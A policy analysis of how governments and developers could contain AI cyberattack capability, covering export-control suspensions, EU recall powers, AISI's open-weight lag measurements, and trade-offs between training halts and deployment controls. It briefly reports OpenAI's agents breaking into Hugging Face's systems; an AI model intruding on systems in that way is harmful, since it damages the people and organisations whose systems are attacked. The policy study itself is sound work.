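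The order relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

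Lawyers disagree about whether answering a prompt counts as an export. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a customer of a closed model sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

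Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will answer that access could eventually give the technology away through distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules exclude finished programs from this kind of export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

Rozenshtein considers another basis, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for cyberattack tools. This would support controls on those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably keep those answers from foreign users.

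A control on the weights fits export law best but would achieve little here. Because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, the control would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers. Some of those employees might be the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

No court ruled on the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, and that these letters do not need other departments' approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone.

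### The EU's recall power

EU law explicitly allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

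*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes recall as the last stage of enforcement. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, and then request changes or removal. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

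These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This procedure gives a provider more chance to respond than Anthropic had in June, but it may be too slow for an attack that unfolds in hours. Christoph also doubts that the AI Office has enough staff and says that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

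In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a more explicit shutdown power than the one Commerce used.

### What users and defenders lose

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists the work the suspension created for business customers. A company had to find every product and internal tool that might call the suspended models, including tools from outside suppliers, and disable or reroute them. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might not have known that its software depended on Fable. Before choosing a replacement, the company had to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and its testing requirements.

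In *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Thubron reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. That seems like a lot of harm from losing a product that had been available for three days, and no court tested the claim. A recall after a year could do more damage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries, suddenly losing a model could cause major economic harm or even deaths. They advise developers to arrange fallback systems in advance and to agree with customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model.

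Defenders in the exempted US organisations lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and other partners lost it for longer. Some of them could probably keep working with the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. The number of repairs the suspension delayed is unknown.

The longer-lasting harm may be a loss of trust. Andrew Bloster, a research manager at the software security company Black Duck, told ITPro that security leaders were now wary of models that a provider could launch and then pull from the global market. Open-weight models don't carry that risk. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the attack after the safeguards on US models hindered its work.

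Frequent recalls could therefore move customers to models that nobody can withdraw. Bloster's remark is only one expert's impression, and there is no count of how many customers switched after June.

### Copies that stay in use

A recall stops new requests to a model. Attackers keep any exploit code the model has already written for them, and they can connect their scaffolds to a different model. Distilled or stolen copies also keep running.

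The largest gap is open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The EU can request a recall of an open-weight model too, but the provider cannot disable copies on private machines. US export law is no better suited, because it has an exception for widely disseminated software that might cover published weights, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

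How much this matters depends on what those copies can do. In 2026, AISI compared two recent open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran models on "The Last Ones", usually ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. To estimate how far each open-weight model lagged behind closed ones, AISI looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

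| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the closed frontier's time horizon would be roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of an open-weight model.

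A run of the same length with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough to buy about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far through the network, and retrying does not help with a step that a model can never complete. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models solved every time. On those tasks, the open-weight models were cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

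AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ. It made no special effort to improve the models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do. The same closed models remained the closest matches when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 narrow tasks. AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and regards the range results as weaker evidence. Safeguards hardly affected its tests of the open-weight models.

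### Kimi K3 and later models

Other tests broadly agree, but the lag depends on what testers measure. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier on overall capability. AISI's estimate, for narrow cyber tasks, was five months.

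Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that, in joint testing, the model finished all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so about three months earlier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

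Measuring the gap by the first successful run understates it. One success in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A 41-task test of exploit development showed a wider gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

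Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found both progress and limits. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, its test of long, multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any CyScenarioBench challenge. But Kimi K3 solved no challenges in FrontierCyber, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each solved dozens.

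Kimi K3 is also hard to run privately. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of 16 H100 chips. Many users would have to rent machines, and a cloud company could cut off some of them by refusing to host the model. That is the nearest thing to recalling an open-weight model, but it could not stop a state or a well-funded group with its own hardware.

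Later comparisons don't show the lag closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level closed frontier models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its developer attributes every gain to post-training. A halt on pre-training alone would not have stopped that improvement.

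A November test by the evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference in performance. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals on two simulated company networks, while GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI offered for this work through Daybreak, achieved 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Two scenarios are too few to overturn the broader measurements, but the results suggest that a vetted user's advantage may be small on some realistic tasks.

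### The time defenders have to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards. A fix works whichever model an attacker uses, including copies that nobody can recall.

Early access seems to help organisations find flaws. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large US firms with access to Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, based on a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain was about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

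Repairs have been much slower. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month, but by early June its participants had reported 1,596 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97 of those, about 6%. The programme was then only two months old, and maintainers had probably received many of the reports recently, so the eventual share should be higher.

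Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that AI can draft repairs cheaply, but people still have to check them, approve them and install them on working systems. For example, a hospital may have to test an update against its medical equipment before installing it. A large software company may be able to repair its own products in a few months, but some organisations that use them may need longer to install the repairs.

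A recall can also use up some of this time. The 19 days between the June order and Fable's return were 9% to 16% of a 4-to-7-month lag. Defenders who could keep working with other models lost less time, while developers of open-weight models could keep training throughout.

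## Combining a halt with deployment controls

During a training halt, people can still get more out of the models they have. Deployment controls could limit some of this, and the halt could limit the training of stronger models, which deployment controls alone would still allow. However, most proposals for slowing AI focus on new models and deal only briefly with those already in use.

### What the proposals would do about models in use

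Early plans mainly concerned development. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause some research and development whenever a model fails. Other developers would pause related work until suitable precautions were in place. A model already on the market could fail such a test after people found better ways to use it, but pausing research would not by itself end their access to the model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also targeted development, proposing a worldwide moratorium on dangerous work.

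MIRI's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let companies keep running existing models, including current versions of ChatGPT. Inspectors would monitor the chips mainly to make sure nobody used them for forbidden training. They could require slower connections between chips, because training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. If they still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch off those chips and any service running on them.

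These checks would not stop customers from misusing a permitted service. MIRI writes that if a model can cause catastrophe through ordinary use, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". It expects the inference controls to be more invasive, and thinks checking that nobody is using an old model dangerously is much harder than checking that nobody is creating a new one. In August 2025, MIRI could postpone the checks on use because existing models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Astra's Critical rating makes those checks difficult to postpone for cyberattacks.

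The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 28, 2026, a single sentence according to Notebookcheck, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The request builds on existing work "to monitor frontier model releases" but does not mention access limits, later re-testing or recall. The signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not call for an immediate one, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

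Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and procedures for reviewing models (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the agency's duties, which include monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Those duties could cover models already on the market.

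The bill's definition of superintelligence also partly accounts for elicitation, since it includes systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or greater abilities across a broad range of tasks. But the summary does not specify whether customers could keep using existing models during the pause, and it does not mention open-weight models. No agency could remove a capability from copies of open-weight models on private machines. Even in a closed model, it would be difficult to remove cyber capability without damaging the general programming skill it depends on.

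Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlines five principles for legislation instead: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training".

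Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the second principle would let the government block a model's commercial release as well as its training or use inside the company. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that the fifth would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. That power might apply to a released model if better scaffolds carried it past a threshold and somebody tested it again.

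Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 is clearer about withdrawal. It would let a government agency "block or pull" dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment. But Anthropic's rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer whose largest model took as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 operations, would not be covered.

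### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic has tried a small version of combining a halt with deployment controls. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The hold does not apply to models already on sale.

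Anthropic also waits 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before letting it help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A rule of this kind could also make a training halt harder to evade. Ruiloba Portilla describes a loop in which a developer runs an existing model for a long time to produce good training examples, then uses them to train a better model of about the same size. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies are doing this on a large scale, but cheaper inference has made it more practical. A limit on training compute applies only to the second step, so a halt may need some control over the first.

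### Four packages compared

The table compares a halt, deployment controls and two ways of combining them. It assumes that the halt binds every frontier developer. "Served models" are closed models that a developer runs for its customers. The deployment controls on them include vetting, monitoring and re-testing. Limits on open-weight releases would stop developers from publishing any model above a set level of cyber capability.

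| Package | Successor models | Elicitation of served models | Elicitation of open-weight models | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt only | Nobody trains them | Continues within whatever safeguards developers choose | Continues, and developers behind the frontier can catch up with it | They lose the next model's help |
| Deployment controls only | Developers train them and can reserve them for vetted users | Developers limit and monitor it | Continues on stronger and stronger models | Unvetted defenders face refusals, but vetted ones get each new model |
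| Halt and deployment controls | Nobody trains them | Developers limit and monitor it | Continues, and developers behind the frontier can catch up with it | They lose the next model's help, and unvetted ones face refusals |
| Both, with limits on open-weight releases | Nobody trains them | Developers limit and monitor it | Continues on published models, but no model above the limit joins them | The same, and they get no stronger model to run privately |

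The third package depends heavily on which training the halt forbids. If it forbids only training beyond the present frontier, a developer several months behind can keep training until it catches up, then publish the weights. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would prevent much of this even without a rule on publishing, because it is about a third of the training compute used for DeepSeek-V3.

A low limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about a year a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit, which helps explain why MIRI also wants to restrict research on training methods.

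Deployment controls are also less effective against states than against criminals. A government could let its own intelligence services use a domestic company's strongest model without the usual safeguards, and other governments would find that hard to detect.

### An illustration with dates

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose every developer of closed frontier models stops training on January 1, 2027, and limits access to its strongest model. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed models on that day, the lag AISI measured in 2026. Time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months until then.

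The table shows the ratio of the frozen model's time horizon to the best open-weight model's, with the same token budget for both.

| Date | Open-weight developers keep their past pace | Open-weight developers stop too |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 (day 0) | 1.8 to 2.8 times | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| March 1 | 1.3 to 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| May 1 | Equal to 1.6 times | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| August 1 | No lead | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

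In the middle column, access limits withhold less capability from attackers each month. By sometime between May and August, an attacker who can't get past the limits can download a model about as good as the frozen one. After that, the limits withhold very little from attackers with enough hardware to run it, though they still let developers monitor the people who use served models.

The dates could easily come later. Open-weight developers might slow down if they had been learning from the outputs of new closed models (distillation), because a freeze would leave them nothing new to copy. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called this summer for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The starting lag is also uncertain. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a 12-month lag would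 move the last date to January 2028.

The gap lasts in the right-hand column, but the open-weight models already on private machines can still improve through elicitation. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget made recent models' time horizons at least six times longer. If the best open-weight model gained that much, its time horizon would be two to three times as long as the frozen model's on the original budget. The frozen model would keep its lead if its users raised their budgets equally, but an attacker can succeed with a weaker model if it is good enough for the target.

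A sixfold gain may be too high an estimate for long intrusions, since GLM-5.2 stalled on "The Last Ones" even with 100 million tokens. Larger budgets alone can also produce this gain only once. If open-weight training stopped, the models already published would therefore keep improving for a while, then probably improve much more slowly.

### Is the combination too costly to agree on?

MIRI concedes that there is "not yet political will" for its agreement. It expects the plan would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the US lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how every laboratory might be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that slows alone falls behind. Adding deployment controls and limits on open-weight releases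 to a halt would give negotiators more to disagree about.

It would also give people more reason to distrust those who propose the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised Amodei's plan, saying that rules aimed only at laboratories with armies of lawyers let those laboratories write them. Hot Air suspects that Anthropic's plan serves Anthropic's own interests. Limits on open-weight releases are especially vulnerable to this charge because they would remove some of closed developers' cheapest competition.

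Deployment controls add little to the political difficulty of a halt, because the two don't need all the same people to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet users, block requests and monitor accounts, and a national law could make other companies do the same. The US government forced the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June without a treaty. AI Futures Project thinks it could also require American companies to slow frontier development today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown more effective and cheaper.

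Most of that cost comes from the halt itself and from limits on open-weight releases. Both need the cooperation of China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a US pause. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

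MIRI proposes building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries. Delay has drawbacks in this plan, because more chips spread in the meantime and use becomes harder to monitor as models improve. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, so companies would need government support for them.

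This reply is convincing for deployment controls and for a short national slowdown, but much weaker for the fourth package. No staged plan has yet brought China or the main open-weight developers under a binding limit, and a government whose companies have nearly caught up has a strong reason to wait a few months before signing.

### Would defenders lose more than attackers?

Combining a halt with deployment controls could leave defenders worse off in two ways. The halt denies them a successor that might find flaws existing models miss, as Astra found flaws that Sol had missed. Access limits make existing models less useful to defenders who haven't passed vetting, while attackers keep their open-weight models, scaffolds and any stolen accounts.

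Trusted access partly addresses this. A vetted hospital or software company could use the frozen model with fewer refusals, while an unvetted attacker would be limited to something weaker. The halt would also keep the successor from attackers. Defenders may also need time more than they need the successor, because Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people could repair them. A stronger model would have found more flaws, but people would still have had to check and install the repairs.

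Some developers also give this reason for slowing down. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said companies might have to pace development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". MIRI accepts that organisations may eventually be able to protect all critical computer systems, but expects AI to be able to attack them before defenders have finished. La Nación reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 of its own internal vulnerabilities. Smaller organisations can't work at that rate, so they would benefit most from the extra time if governments or security companies helped them use it.

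The reply works best while the restricted model is clearly ahead of open-weight models. In the middle column of the illustration, keeping the same access limits after August would mostly inconvenience honest users. Developers could avoid this by regularly testing open-weight models and removing restrictions on tasks those models can already do. If open-weight developers also halted training, the limits would stay useful for much longer, and small defenders would need lasting access to the restricted model.

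Defenders who must run models privately, such as hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company, have the strongest complaint about the fourth package, because they would keep the models they have but could not download better ones. A developer could install its closed model on their own protected machines, but each installation would give thieves another place to steal the weights.

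### Is a partial halt better than none?

Insisting on both a training halt and deployment controls could mean getting neither, whereas a training halt alone would at least prevent the next model. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. This suggests that a training halt would still limit the best results people can get, even if capability rises after the halt begins.

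The same evidence suggests starting a training-only halt early. If elicitation during a halt can add about as much capability as a year of new models would have, a halt meant to keep capability below a dangerous level has to begin about a year before models reach that level on small budgets. Ruiloba Portilla similarly advises governments to allow for gains from inference when they set training limits. A model has already been rated Critical, so a halt that starts now has no such margin, which makes deployment controls more important.

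A halt can also be partial because some developers refuse to join, which makes the case for it much weaker. In the illustration, open-weight models reach the frozen model's level by August 2027 with or without the freeze. Without it, however, vetted defenders would have had a model 4 to 7 months more advanced by then. A freeze that binds only closed developers can therefore take away defenders' head start without making the models attackers run privately any less capable.

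Such a freeze still prevents accidents during the training of closed models, and it leaves less for thieves to steal and competitors to copy. A short freeze does little harm. If every closed developer had paused for six weeks, as Anthropic did, open-weight developers working at their past pace would have closed between a fifth and a third of the gap with closed models.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is an argument against a halt that not everyone joins. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei does not say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. Amodei's other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would also apply to that pause, so he may still oppose it.

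A training halt that binds everyone near the frontier is worth having to contain cyber capability, even if nobody can agree on deployment controls. A halt that binds only closed developers is worth having for a few weeks or months, if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Neither halt is a reason to delay deployment controls, because closed developers can tighten those while governments negotiate.
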